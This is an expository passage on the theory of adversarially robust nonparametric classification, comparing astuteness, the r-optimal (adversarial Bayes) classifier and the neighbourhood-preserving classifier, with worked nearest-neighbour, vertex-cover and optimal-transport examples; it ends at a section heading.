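# Targets for robust learning: astuteness, the r-optimal classifier and the neighbourhood-preserving classifier

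## What does a learning rule converge to, and why does robustness reopen the question?

A *classifier* is a function that assigns a label to every possible input, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. A *learning rule* takes a set of labelled examples and returns a classifier. Statistical learning theory studies what this classifier becomes as the number of examples grows without limit. For many simple rules, the classical answer is that its accuracy approaches the highest that any classifier can reach on the data in question. The Bayes classifier has this accuracy, and theorists measure learning rules against it.

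Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake. Many accurate classifiers fail on them, and the Bayes classifier can too. If we also require robustness to small alterations, more than one classifier could reasonably be called ideal, and their predictions sometimes differ.

### Inputs, labels and the Bayes classifier

Inputs $x$ belong to a metric space, a set with a distance $d$ between any two of its points. An unknown distribution $\mathcal{D}$ generates each input and then its label $y$, which is $+1$ with probability $\eta(x)$ and $-1$ otherwise. The *support* is, loosely, where the data are. *An adaptive nearest neighbor rule for classification* (2019) defines it formally as the set of points for which every ball around the point, however small, has positive probability. If the space is separable, as every space of practical interest here is, a random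 input falls in the support with probability 1.

*When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) gives an example in which the inputs lie on the line from 0 to 1. The positive examples are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 0.25, and the negative examples over the interval from 0.5 to 1. We assume the two classes are equally common. $\eta$ is 1 on the left interval and 0 on the right one, and no data appear between 0.25 and 0.5.

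The accuracy of a classifier $f$ is the probability that it labels a random example correctly, $A(f,\mathcal{D}) = P[f(x)=y]$. At any one input a classifier has to commit to a label, and it is right with probability $\eta(x)$ if it chooses $+1$ and $1-\eta(x)$ if it chooses $-1$. The best policy is to choose the more probable label everywhere, and this is the Bayes classifier:

$$g^*(x) = +1 \ \text{ if } \eta(x) \ge \tfrac12, \qquad g^*(x) = -1 \ \text{ if } \eta(x) < \tfrac12.$$

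Where $\eta(x)$ is exactly one half, both labels give the same accuracy, so the choice in the formula is a convention. In the picture, the Bayes classifier has accuracy 1. If labelling errors flip each label with probability 0.1, the Bayes classifier stays the same but its accuracy falls to 0.9, because no classifier can predict the flips.

### What consistency requires

A learning rule $M$ is *consistent* if, for every distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, there is a sample size $N$ such that for all $n \ge N$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over a random sample $S$ of $n$ examples,

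$$A(M(S),\mathcal{D}) \ge A(g^*,\mathcal{D}) - \varepsilon.$$

With enough data, then, the rule almost always comes as close to the Bayes accuracy as one likes. The number $N$ may depend on the distribution, so a consistent rule can need a lot of data on some distributions.

Collins, Kumari and Pestov (2020), in *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension*, call a rule *universally* consistent if it is consistent for every distribution. They recount that Charles Stone proved in 1977 that the $k$-nearest-neighbour rule has this property in Euclidean space of any finite dimension, the first such proof for any rule. The result does not carry over to every metric space. Collins and colleagues adapt a 1979 construction by David Preiss to give a distribution in infinite-dimensional Hilbert space where small balls around the points of one class hold overwhelmingly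 more probability of the other class. The points near them therefore mostly have the wrong label, no matter how many there are.

Nearest neighbours belong to a larger family, the *weight functions*. Given a training sample $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, a weight function assigns to each training point a weight $w_i(x)$ that measures how much it counts in classifying $x$. The weights are non-negative, add up to 1, and may depend on the training inputs but not on their labels. The prediction is $+1$ if $\sum_i w_i(x)\,y_i > 0$ and $-1$ otherwise, a weighted vote. Three members of the family recur in the literature on robustness:

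- The $k_n$-nearest-neighbour rule gives weight $1/k_n$ to each of the $k_n$ training points closest to $x$ and none to the rest.
- A kernel classifier gives each training point a weight proportional to $K(d(x,x_i)/h_n)$, where $K$ is typically a function that falls off with distance, such as the Gaussian, and the bandwidth $h_n$ sets the scale of the fall.
- A histogram classifier cuts the space into cubes, keeps splitting any cube that contains more than $k_n$ training points, and takes an equal vote among the points that share a cube with $x$. If the cube is empty, the prediction is $-1$ by default.

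The nearest-neighbour rule is consistent only if $k_n$ satisfies two conditions, which Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, call *precision* and *locality*. Precision means that $k_n \to \infty$, so that chance errors in the voters' labels cancel out. Locality means that $k_n/n \to 0$, so that the voters are a vanishing share of the data and get closer to $x$. Taking $k_n$ near $\sqrt n$ satisfies both conditions, giving 100 voters out of 10,000 examples and 1,000 out of a million.

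The version of the picture with flipped labels shows what goes wrong without precision. The nearest neighbour's label and the test label are each flipped one time in ten, so the accuracy of the 1-nearest-neighbour rule converges to $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$ as the data grows. Three voters raise the limit to about 0.878 and five to about 0.893. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) makes the same point with 100 neighbours. The rule errs much less often than with one, but it is still not consistent because the number of voters is fixed. Dropping locality is worse, because if all $n$ points vote, the rule predicts the more common label everywhere. Stone's theorem turns precision and locality into conditions on weight functions in general.

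### What accuracy leaves open

The Bayes classifier is defined using $\eta(x)$, the probability that an input at $x$ has label $+1$. This probability is undefined for inputs that never occur, so the Bayes classifier is determined only on the support. In the picture, a classifier can label the gap in any way and still have accuracy 1. Consistency depends only on accuracy, so it doesn't constrain the labels in the gap either.

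Consistent rules fill the gap differently. If the histogram classifier starts from the interval from 0 to 1, halving it and then halving its left half creates a cell from 0.25 to 0.5. No training point ever lands in this cell, so it never splits again, and the whole gap gets the default label $-1$. With the nearest-neighbour rule, the rightmost positive example approaches 0.25 and the leftmost negative one approaches 0.5 as data accumulate, so the border between the two predicted labels moves towards the midpoint, 0.375. Both rules reach accuracy 1 on these data in the limit.

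Suppose an attacker shifts a positive input from 0.22 to 0.28, which lies in the gap. The nearest-neighbour rule still labels it $+1$, but the histogram labels it $-1$. Because an attacker can move inputs off the support, a classifier's labels in a region of probability zero can affect its robustness.

The gap is easy to see on a line, but real data may have many more directions that lead away from them. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) reviews research on the hypothesis that natural data lie on or near a low-dimensional surface in a higher-dimensional space. Some of the theoretical work it covers links a classifier's vulnerability to the difference in dimension between the surface and the space.

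Accuracy doesn't fully determine a classifier, even on the support. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, points out that two classifiers that agree except on a set of probability zero have the same ordinary error but can have different error under attack. Flipping the Bayes classifier's label at every rational number gives an extreme case in the running picture. A uniformly random input is rational with probability zero, so accuracy remains 1, but every input now has a point with the other label arbitrarily close to it.

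### Robustness radius and astuteness

The usual attacker in this literature acts at test time. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) describes an attacker who knows the training data and the type of classifier but cannot interfere with training. The attacker may replace an input $x$ with any *perturbation* $x'$ within distance $r$ of it, and succeeds if the classifier gives $x'$ a different label. In the paper's example, someone defaces a stop sign so slightly that people do not notice, but a vehicle's classifier labels it a yield sign.

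The *robustness radius* of a classifier $f$ at $x$ is the distance to the nearest point that $f$ labels differently,

$$\rho(f,x) = \inf\{\, d(x,x') : f(x') \ne f(x) \,\}.$$

One might ask for a classifier whose robustness radius is at least $r$ everywhere. In Euclidean space only a constant classifier meets that demand, since any classifier that uses both labels has a border somewhere, and inputs next to the border have a radius near zero. Wang and colleagues therefore count robustness only at inputs that the data distribution produces, and they require the label to be correct as well. The resulting measure is *astuteness at radius* $r$, the probability that the classifier gives the correct label to an input and to every point within distance $r$ of it:

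$$A_r(f,\mathcal{D}) = P_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\, f(x') = y \ \text{ for all } x' \in B(x,r) \,\big],$$

where $B(x,r)$ is the closed ball of radius $r$ around $x$. Some papers, including Wang and colleagues', ask instead for $f(x)=y$ and $\rho(f,x)\ge r$. The two versions can differ only at inputs whose robustness radius is exactly $r$.

At $r=0$ the ball contains only the point $x$, so astuteness equals accuracy. As $r$ grows, astuteness cannot increase. In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) state that astuteness equals accuracy minus the probability that an input is correctly classified but has a perturbation within $r$ that changes the prediction. In the picture, the histogram classifier at $r=0.1$ is not astute on the positive inputs between 0.15 and 0.25. These are two fifths of the positive class and a fifth of all the data, so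 astuteness is 0.8, as Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri report in their 2020 paper.

A constant classifier shows why correctness has to be part of the measure. The rule that always predicts $+1$ has an infinite robustness radius at every input but is right on only half of the examples, so its astuteness in the picture is 0.5 at every radius. The table compares it with three ways of labelling the gap. The last two columns give the share of inputs that are labelled correctly under every perturbation of the given size.

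| Classifier | Accuracy | Astuteness at 0.1 | Astuteness at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ throughout the gap (histogram) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Border at 0.375 (nearest neighbours) | 1 | 1 | 0.775 |
| Border at 0.45 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Always $+1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The border at 0.375 is best at radius 0.1, but the border at 0.45 is better at radius 0.2. At the larger radius some inputs have to be given up, and giving up negative ones loses less probability mass because the positive class occupies a shorter interval and is twice as dense there.

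Astuteness assumes that a perturbation of size $r$ never changes the right answer. With $r=0.3$, an input at 0.22 can move to 0.52, well among the negative examples, and a classifier must still label it $+1$ there to be astute at that input. Astuteness is also harder to measure than accuracy. A test set is enough to estimate accuracy, but astuteness requires a guarantee that the classifier gives the same label to every point within $r$ of an input. Wang and colleagues approximate it in their experiments by running standard attacks, which overestimates astuteness whenever the attacks miss a perturbation that would have worked.

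### From a score to a target

Astuteness scores any classifier on a given distribution at a given radius, whereas a target is the classifier that a learning rule should approach as its data grow. For accuracy, the target follows easily from the score, because the Bayes classifier maximises accuracy and its definition involves no radius. For robustness, we must choose a radius or define the target without one, and decide how much accuracy to give up.

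Current work still disagrees on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues compare a classifier's error under attack with the ordinary Bayes error, while other recent analyses compare it with the lowest error that any classifier can achieve under attack. No amount of data removes the difference between these two benchmarks. In the picture at $r=0.2$, the classifier with its border at 0.375 has an accuracy under attack that is 0.225 below the Bayes accuracy. Of this gap, 0.15 is unavoidable at that radius and only 0.075 comes from having the border in the wrong place.

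The question is therefore which classifier a consistent learning rule should converge to when an attacker can perturb the classifier's inputs. Wang and colleagues propose that the learned classifier should become robust wherever the Bayes classifier is. In *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) propose the *r-optimal classifier*, any classifier with the highest possible astuteness at a fixed radius $r$. Frank and others call this the adversarial Bayes classifier, and at $r=0$ it is the Bayes classifier. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) propose the *neighbourhood-preserving classifier*, which gives every point the Bayes label of the nearest point of the support and so does not depend on a radius. In the running picture, its border is at 0.375, while the border of the r-optimal classifier at $r=0.2$ is at 0.45.

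## Is it enough to be robust wherever the Bayes classifier is robust?

Wang and colleagues ask a learning rule to become astute at radius $r$ only where the Bayes classifier is. Inputs near the border between the two Bayes labels are exempt, because the Bayes classifier is not robust there.

Their analysis borrows from the standard split of a rule's error into bias and variance. *Distributional robustness* corresponds to bias. It is the expected share of inputs at which the trained classifier has a robustness radius of at least $r$ as the training set grows without limit, so a rule with low distributional robustness stays fragile however much data it gets. *Finite-sample robustness* corresponds to variance and describes how the same share behaves at a given sample size. *Algorithmic robustness* covers differences between training procedures, such as two variants of nearest neighbours that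 use the same data.

### A fixed number of neighbours

Wang and colleagues first analyse the $k$-nearest-neighbour rule with a fixed $k$. At any input $x$ in the support with $\eta(x)$ strictly between 0 and 1, the rule's robustness radius tends to zero in probability as the sample size $n$ grows, provided that the inputs have a density and $\eta$ is continuous around $x$.

The proof relies on unlucky labels near $x$. For any small distance $\varepsilon$, we can place $m$ separate balls within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. With enough data, each ball contains at least $k$ training points, so no two centres share any of their $k$ nearest neighbours, and the neighbours' labels are independent. At each centre there is a small but fixed probability that all $k$ neighbours have label $+1$, and another that all have label $-1$. With enough balls, each event almost certainly happens at some centre. The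 classifier then predicts $+1$ at one point within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ and $-1$ at another, so one of these predictions differs from its prediction at $x$.

If errors flip one label in ten, three neighbours all have flipped labels with probability $0.1^3 = 0.001$. Among 3,000 separate balls, this happens at least once with probability about 95%. However small $\varepsilon$ is, 3,000 such balls fit inside a ball of radius $\varepsilon$. The 3-nearest-neighbour rule therefore has a limiting accuracy of about 0.878 but a limiting astuteness of zero at every positive radius.

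The result does not apply where labels are certain. If $\eta$ is exactly 1, or exactly 0, throughout a large enough surrounding region, all training points there have the same label, and Wang and colleagues prove that a constant $k$ is then enough for robustness.

### A growing number of neighbours

For accuracy, it is enough that the vote is right at a typical input. An attacker can search the whole ball around an input for a place where the vote goes wrong, so the vote has to be right everywhere in the ball at once. Wang and colleagues ensure this by making $k_n$ so large that, with high probability, the average label in every ball with $k_n$ training points is close to its expected value. Their condition is

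$$k_n \ \ge\ \frac{C\sqrt{d\,n\log n + n\log(1/\delta)}}{\Delta_n},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions, $C$ is a constant, $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure and $\Delta_n$ is a margin that shrinks to zero. Since $\Delta_n$ shrinks, $k_n$ has to grow slightly faster than $\sqrt{dn\log n}$.

To say where the rule becomes robust, they define the *probability radius* $r_p(x)$, the smallest radius at which a ball around $x$ has probability at least $p$. With $p$ slightly above $k_n/n$, this ball almost certainly contains the $k_n$ voters. The positive part of the *r-robust, Δ-strict interior* is

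$$\mathcal{X}^+_{r,\Delta,p} = \{x \in \text{support} : \eta(x'') > \tfrac12+\Delta \ \text{ for all } x' \in B^o(x,r),\ x'' \in B(x', r_p(x'))\},$$

where $B^o$ is an open ball. The negative part has $\eta(x'') < \frac12-\Delta$ instead. Here $x'$ is a perturbed input and $x''$ is any place from which its voters may come. For $x$ to be in the interior, the voters must favour the same label by a margin of $\Delta$ wherever the attacker moves $x$.

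When $\Delta$ and $p$ are both zero, the voters' region shrinks to $x'$, and the interior contains inputs at which the Bayes classifier has a robustness radius of at least $r$. For positive $\Delta$ and $p$, Wang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the $k_n$-nearest-neighbour rule has robustness radius $r$ throughout the interior. If $k_n/n$ also tends to zero as the data grow, so do $\Delta_n$ and $p_n$, and under some continuity conditions the interior expands to the robust region of the Bayes classifier.

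Suppose the inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and $\eta(x)=x$. The Bayes border is at 0.5 and the Bayes accuracy is 0.75. At $r=0.1$ the Bayes classifier is robust below 0.4 and above 0.6, so its astuteness is 0.64. With $\Delta=0.05$ and $p=0.1$, the probability radius is 0.05 away from the ends of the interval, so the interior consists of the inputs up to 0.3 and from 0.7 upwards. The guaranteed astuteness is 0.51, and it rises towards 0.64 as $\Delta$ and $p$ shrink. On these data, the 1-nearest-neighbour rule has an accuracy of two thirds and an astuteness of zero in the limit.

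The theorem assumes a very large $k$. For 2,000 examples in two dimensions, $\sqrt{dn\log n}$ is about 174, compared with 45 for $\sqrt n$. For 2,000 images of 784 pixels it is about 3,450, more than the whole training set, and the constants in the theorem raise these numbers further. Wang and colleagues left open whether $k$ needs to grow this fast. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri showed in 2021 that any $k_n$ growing faster than $\log n$ is enough for a different target, the neighbourhood-preserving classifier.

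### A modified 1-nearest-neighbour rule

Because so large a $k$ is impractical, Wang and colleagues also propose a way to make a single neighbour robust. One neighbour works well if differently labelled training points are far apart and test inputs fall close to training points. Their algorithm removes training points until the first condition holds:

1. For each training point, average the labels (written as 0 and 1) of its $k_n = 3\log(2n/\delta)/\Delta^2$ nearest training points. If the average is more than $\Delta$ away from one half, the majority label becomes the point's *confident label*. Otherwise the point has none.
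2. Mark a training point if its own label equals its confident label and every training point within distance $r$ has that same confident label.
3. Keep all the marked points and as many others as possible, provided that no two kept points with different labels are within $r$ of each other.
4. Classify new inputs by their nearest kept point.

A simpler method would keep the largest separated subset without marking any points, as adversarial pruning later did. Wang and colleagues rejected this because they considered that subset unstable even for large samples. The marked points fix the classifier's labels in regions where the evidence is clear.

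For a small margin $\tau$, they guarantee that with probability at least $1-2\delta$ the modified rule has a robustness radius of at least $r-2\tau$ at every input that meets two conditions. The input must lie in the interior for radius $r+\tau$, and the region within $\tau$ of it must have enough probability that a training point is likely to fall there. Unlike the theorem for constant $k$, this guarantee covers regions with noisy labels. It requires $k_n$ to grow roughly like $\log n$, apart from the effect of a shrinking $\Delta$.

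The 2017 proof contains a mistake that affects the radius. Suppose an input is within $\tau$ of a marked point, and a kept point of the other class lies just over $r$ from that marked point. After an attacker shifts the input by $s$, the input is at most $s+\tau$ from the marked point but may be only $r-s-\tau$ from the kept point of the other class. The label is safe only if $s$ is below $r/2-\tau$, about half the stated radius. Rabanus Derr of the University of Tübingen pointed out a mistake in this lemma, and Wang and colleagues corrected the proof in a later version. If kept points of different classes are more than $2r$ apart, the same calculation gives a radius of $r-\tau$.

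### The experiments of 2018

Wang and colleagues tested the modified rule on three datasets. Halfmoon is a synthetic set of two interlocking crescents in the plane, with 2,000 training examples. The second set has 1,000 images each of the handwritten digits 1 and 7 from MNIST, with 784 pixels per image. The third, Abalone, has 500 training examples, and the task is to tell older from younger shellfish using seven physical measurements. The baselines were the ordinary 1-nearest-neighbour rule and two versions of it with adversarial training, which adds attacked copies of the training points to the data.

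When the attacker knew everything about the classifier, the modified rule had the highest accuracy under attack on Halfmoon and Abalone at every perturbation size tested. On MNIST it was slightly behind for small perturbations and ahead for large ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker MNIST result to sparse data, since 2,000 images are few for 784 dimensions. At the largest perturbation discussed, a Euclidean distance of 3, some altered digits were ambiguous even to people. The results were similar when the attacker could only query the classifier and had to attack a substitute trained on its answers, although these attacks were weaker.

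Robustness on MNIST also reduced ordinary accuracy somewhat. A neural network trained to imitate the modified rule was right on 94.8% of the test digits and agreed with the rule on 98.7%, so the rule's accuracy was between 93.5% and 96.1%. The same calculation gives at least 98.0% for the ordinary 1-nearest-neighbour rule.

These attacks were not the strongest possible. Yang and colleagues later computed the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example, measuring distance by the largest change in any coordinate and reducing the digits to 25 dimensions. Against the undefended 1-nearest-neighbour rule on MNIST, the direct attack used by Wang and colleagues needed an average perturbation of 0.161, while the exact attack needed 0.070. Under the exact attack, the modified rule doubled the average robustness radius on the two-dimensional Halfmoon data but raised it by only 6% on the sparse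 image data of MNIST. Across nine datasets, which did not include Abalone, the modified rule's average radius was 1.05 to 4.69 times that of the undefended rule.

### Where the Bayes classifier is a poor guide

The definition of the interior uses $\eta$ at every point within $r$ of an input, so the target is ambiguous wherever an attacker can move inputs off the support. A more serious problem appears when the data fill the space. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, in their 2020 paper, take inputs uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and let $\eta$ oscillate with a period shorter than $r$. Their printed formula, $\frac12+\sin(4\pi x/r)$, takes values below 0 and above 1, so the sine needs a factor of one half to make $\eta$ a probability:

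$$\eta(x) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sin\!\left(\frac{4\pi x}{r}\right).$$

The period is $r/2$. With $r=0.1$, the interval contains 20 full periods, and the Bayes label changes every 0.025. At each input the Bayes classifier is right with probability $\frac12+\frac12|\sin(4\pi x/r)|$. The average of $|\sin|$ over a full period is $2/\pi$, so the Bayes accuracy is

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{2}{\pi} = \tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi \approx 0.818.$$

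Every input is within 0.0125 of a change of label, except those next to the ends of the interval, which are at most 0.025 away. An attacker who can move an input by 0.1 can therefore always change the prediction, so the Bayes classifier has astuteness zero at that radius. The rule that always predicts $+1$ is right with probability $\eta(x)$, which averages one half, and no perturbation affects it, so its accuracy and astuteness are both 0.5.

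Since the Bayes classifier is not astute anywhere in this example, every classifier meets the target, including one that always chooses the less likely label. As the sample grows, the nearest-neighbour rule with a growing $k_n$ converges to the Bayes classifier here, so its accuracy approaches 0.818 and its astuteness approaches zero.

Rapid oscillation is an extreme case, but a single thin strip can also make the Bayes classifier fragile on much of the data. Suppose that $\eta$ is 0.9 everywhere on the interval except in a strip of width 0.02 in the middle, where it is 0.45. The Bayes classifier predicts $-1$ in the strip. This gains 0.002 in accuracy over always predicting $+1$, but it makes the classifier fragile at every input within 0.1 of the strip, which is 22% of the data.

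| Data | Classifier | Accuracy | Astuteness at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating $\eta$ | Bayes | 0.818 | 0 |
| Oscillating $\eta$ | Always $+1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Thin strip | Bayes | 0.893 | 0.702 |
| Thin strip | Always $+1$ | 0.891 | 0.891 |

In the strip example, both classifiers are astute wherever the Bayes classifier is, so both meet the target equally well, although their astuteness differs by 0.189. The target sets only a minimum, which is low wherever the Bayes labels change over short distances.

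Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also raise this objection to the modified 1-nearest-neighbour rule, since its robust regions approach those of the Bayes classifier. The objection applies to the rule's guarantee, but the algorithm can do better. With plenty of oscillating data, the rule marks no points, because every training point has others within $r$ that lack its confident label. Only the third step remains, and the largest separated subset then has a single label, since keeping both labels would mean discarding every point in a gap between them. The resulting classifier is constant and has astuteness 0.5.

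The constant classifier is r-optimal in this example at $r=0.1$, meaning that no classifier has higher astuteness. Any classifier that is robust on inputs of both labels loses astuteness on a strip of width $2r$ at each change of label, and choosing the ends of the strip well recovers less than a fifth of that loss. The Bayes classifier has the lowest possible astuteness.

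## Which classifier has the highest astuteness at a fixed radius?

Wang and colleagues' target requires robustness only around the Bayes classifier, whereas Yang and colleagues maximise astuteness itself. They show that this amounts to choosing for each label a set of inputs on which to be robust, and keeping these sets far enough apart.

### One robust set for each label

For a classifier $f$, let $S_+(f,r)$ be the inputs that have label $+1$ and a robustness radius of at least $r$, and let $S_-(f,r)$ be the same for label $-1$. The classifier is astute at a random example if the input lies in $S_+$ and the true label is $+1$, or if the input lies in $S_-$ and the true label is $-1$. Its astuteness is therefore

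$$A_r(f,\mathcal D)=\int_{S_+(f,r)}\eta\,d\mu+\int_{S_-(f,r)}(1-\eta)\,d\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the inputs. Inputs outside both sets contribute nothing. With more than two labels there is one integral for each.

The two sets cannot be close together. Suppose $u\in S_+(f,r)$ and $v\in S_-(f,r)$ were less than $2r$ apart in a space with a norm, such as Euclidean space. Their midpoint would be less than $r$ from both. It would need the label $+1$ because $u$ has robustness radius at least $r$, and the label $-1$ because $v$ does. Every classifier therefore yields a pair of sets that satisfies the constraint in the following problem:

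$$\max_{S_+,\,S_-}\ \int_{S_+}\eta\,d\mu+\int_{S_-}(1-\eta)\,d\mu\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|u-v\|\ge 2r\ \text{ for all }u\in S_+,\ v\in S_-.$$

Let $S_+^*$ and $S_-^*$ be a pair that attains the maximum. The r-optimal classifier $f^*$ predicts $+1$ at every point within $r$ of $S_+^*$ and $-1$ at every point within $r$ of $S_-^*$. Its label is arbitrary at all other points and at any point exactly $r$ from both sets.

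To see that $f^*$ is optimal, take any $u\in S_+^*$ and any point $z$ less than $r$ from $u$. By the triangle inequality, $z$ is more than $r$ from every point of $S_-^*$, so $f^*(z)=+1$. The robustness radius of $f^*$ at $u$ is therefore at least $r$, and $S_+^*$ lies inside $S_+(f^*,r)$. The same argument works for $S_-^*$. For any other classifier $f$ it follows that

$$A_r(f^*,\mathcal D)\ \ge\ \int_{S_+^*}\eta\,d\mu+\int_{S_-^*}(1-\eta)\,d\mu\ \ge\ \int_{S_+(f,r)}\eta\,d\mu+\int_{S_-(f,r)}(1-\eta)\,d\mu\ =\ A_r(f,\mathcal D).$$

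The first inequality holds because $f^*$ is robust on at least the two chosen sets. The second holds because the sets of $f$ satisfy the constraint, so the value they attain is at most the maximum.

At $r=0$ the constraint always holds, so we have to add that the sets are disjoint, since a classifier gives each input one label. Each input then goes into $S_+$ if $\eta(x)>\frac12$ and into $S_-$ if $\eta(x)<\frac12$, which is the Bayes classifier. Where $\eta(x)=\frac12$, either label is Bayes-optimal, but robustness at very small radii favours some choices. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) proves, under a mild smoothness condition, that as $r$ shrinks to zero the r-optimal classifiers approach a Bayes classifier with the shortest border, where length is weighted by the data density.

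### Where the border goes on a line

In the running example, positive inputs lie between 0 and 0.25 and negative ones between 0.5 and 1. At $r=0.2$, the best sets are the inputs up to 0.25 and the inputs from 0.65 up. These sets are exactly 0.4 apart and have probabilities 0.5 and 0.35, which add up to the astuteness of 0.85 reported earlier for the border at 0.45.

To find a border in general, suppose a classifier on a line predicts $-1$ to the left of $b$ and $+1$ to the right. Write $p_+$ and $p_-$ for the densities of positive and negative examples, scaled so that together they integrate to 1. Moving the border slightly to the right makes some negative inputs near $b-r$ astute and loses some positive inputs near $b+r$. At the best position the gain and the loss balance,

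$$p_+(b+r)=p_-(b-r),$$

provided that the densities are continuous at these points. At $r=0$ this is the usual condition for the Bayes border. Frank proves that it holds at every radius for classifiers whose intervals are all longer than $2r$, and shows how to find all r-optimal classifiers on a line by listing the solutions and comparing their astuteness.

For two equally common normal distributions with the same variance, the border stays at the midpoint of the two means until $r$ reaches half the distance between them. Beyond that radius the constant classifiers are best. If the distributions have the same mean but different variances, the border can move a long way. For example, suppose both classes are equally common and centred at 0, with standard deviation 1 for the positive class and 2 for the negative one. By Frank's formula, the Bayes classifier predicts $+1$ between $-1.36$ and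 $1.36$, and the r-optimal classifier at $r=0.5$ does so between $-2.35$ and $2.35$, so each border moves almost twice as far as an attacker can move an input.

In Frank's other examples, the border moves by at most $r$. Under some continuity conditions, she proves that this always holds when the inputs are uniform on an interval, and also when every label is certain and the data fill an interval.

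### Distributions on finitely many points

When only finitely many inputs occur, choosing the two sets becomes a graph problem. The graph has a node for every input-label pair that occurs, weighted by the pair's probability. An edge joins a positive node to a negative node if some point lies within $r$ of both inputs. An attacker can move either input to that point, where the classifier outputs only one label, so no classifier is astute at both nodes. In Euclidean space, such a point exists when the inputs are at most $2r$ apart. An input with noisy labels has two nodes, which are always joined.

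The nodes at which a classifier is astute therefore have no edges among them. Conversely, take any set of nodes without edges among them, and give the label $+1$ to every point within $r$ of a positive node in the set and $-1$ to all other points. This classifier is astute at every node in the set, because the ball around a negative node in the set contains no point within $r$ of a positive one. The best astuteness is therefore the weight of the heaviest edge-free set. The nodes that such a set leaves out touch every edge, which makes them a *vertex cover*, and so

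$$\max_f A_r(f,\mathcal D)=1-\min\{\text{weight of a vertex cover}\}.$$

Adversarial pruning solves the same problem on a training sample, with equal weights.

For example, let the input $a=0$ occur with label $+1$ and probability 0.35. The input $b=0.15$ occurs with label $-1$ and probability 0.30, and with label $+1$ and probability 0.10. The input $c=0.3$ occurs with label $-1$ and probability 0.25. At $r=0.1$ the four nodes form the chain $a^+ \text{–} b^- \text{–} b^+ \text{–} c^-$. The lightest cover consists of the two nodes at $b$ and has weight 0.40, so the best astuteness is 0.60. A classifier reaches it by being correct and robust at $a$ and $c$ but not at $b$.

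| Radius $r$ | Edges | Lightest cover | Best astuteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.075 | only between the two labels of $b$ | $b^+$, weight 0.10 | 0.90 |
| from 0.075 to below 0.15 | also between neighbouring inputs | $b^+$ and $b^-$, weight 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.15 or more | every positive node to every negative one | $a^+$ and $b^+$, weight 0.45 | 0.55 |

The top row is the Bayes accuracy, and in the bottom row a classifier that always predicts $-1$ is best.

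Because every edge joins a positive node to a negative node, a computer can find the lightest cover quickly by solving a maximum-flow problem. The flow network adds edges from a source to each positive node and from each negative node to a sink. Each added edge has capacity equal to its node's weight, and the original edges have unlimited capacity. Each unit of flow uses up probability at a positive node and a negative node that share an edge, and every cover includes at least one of them, so no flow can exceed the weight of any cover. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the largest flow equals the weight of the lightest cover. In the example at $r=0.1$, the largest flow sends 0.30 from $a^+$ to $b^-$ and 0.10 from $b^+$ to $c^-$, a total of 0.40.

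The equality is guaranteed only for two labels. Suppose three inputs have different labels and probability one third each, and every pair is too close for a classifier to be astute at both. Any classifier is then astute at no more than one input and loses at least two thirds of the probability, but pairing off the probability accounts for a loss of only one half. Yang and colleagues note that finding the largest separated subset is NP-hard with three or more labels, though approximation algorithms exist.

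### The best attack and optimal transport

The flow also gives an attack strategy. In the example, the attacker can move both $a^+$ and $b^-$ to 0.075, and both $b^+$ and $c^-$ to 0.225, without moving any input by more than 0.1. On the altered data, the best classifier predicts $+1$ at 0.075 and $-1$ at 0.225, and is wrong with probability $0.30+0.10=0.40$.

Any attack gives a bound of this kind. However a classifier is built, its error under the worst attack is at least its error under this particular attack, which is at least the Bayes error of the altered data. Frank cites a theorem that, in Euclidean space, the best attack makes the bound exact:

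$$1-\max_f A_r(f,\mathcal D)=\max_{\mathcal D'}\big[\,1-\max_f A(f,\mathcal D')\,\big].$$

Here $\mathcal D'$ ranges over the distributions that an attacker can produce from $\mathcal D$ by moving inputs by at most $r$ without changing their labels. Equivalently, the distribution of each class stays within $r$ of its original in the *Wasserstein-∞ distance*, which is the furthest that any probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

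When the two classes are equally common, the flow turns into a transport problem between them. Pair every positive example with a negative one, and charge a cost of 1 for each pair more than $2r$ apart and 0 for every other pair. If $T_r$ is the lowest possible average cost, then

$$\max_f A_r(f,\mathcal D)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,T_r.$$

*On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021) credits Pydi and Jog (2019) and Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) with relating the lowest error under attack to an optimal transport cost between the classes. The attacker can confuse the two examples in any pair with zero transport cost, so the classifier misclassifies one of them.

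We can check with the formula that no classifier beats 0.85 in the running picture at $r=0.2$. Only negative inputs up to 0.65 are within 0.4 of any positive input, and these make up 30% of the negative class. We can pair them from left to right with the rightmost 30% of the positive class, which runs from 0.175 to 0.25, and each pair is at most 0.4 apart. So $T_{0.2}=0.7$ and the best astuteness is 0.85. The same calculation at other radii gives a best astuteness of 1 up to $r=0.125$, then $1.25-2r$ up to $r=0.375$. Beyond that it is 0.5, which a constant classifier achieves.

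### When the classes are exactly 2r apart

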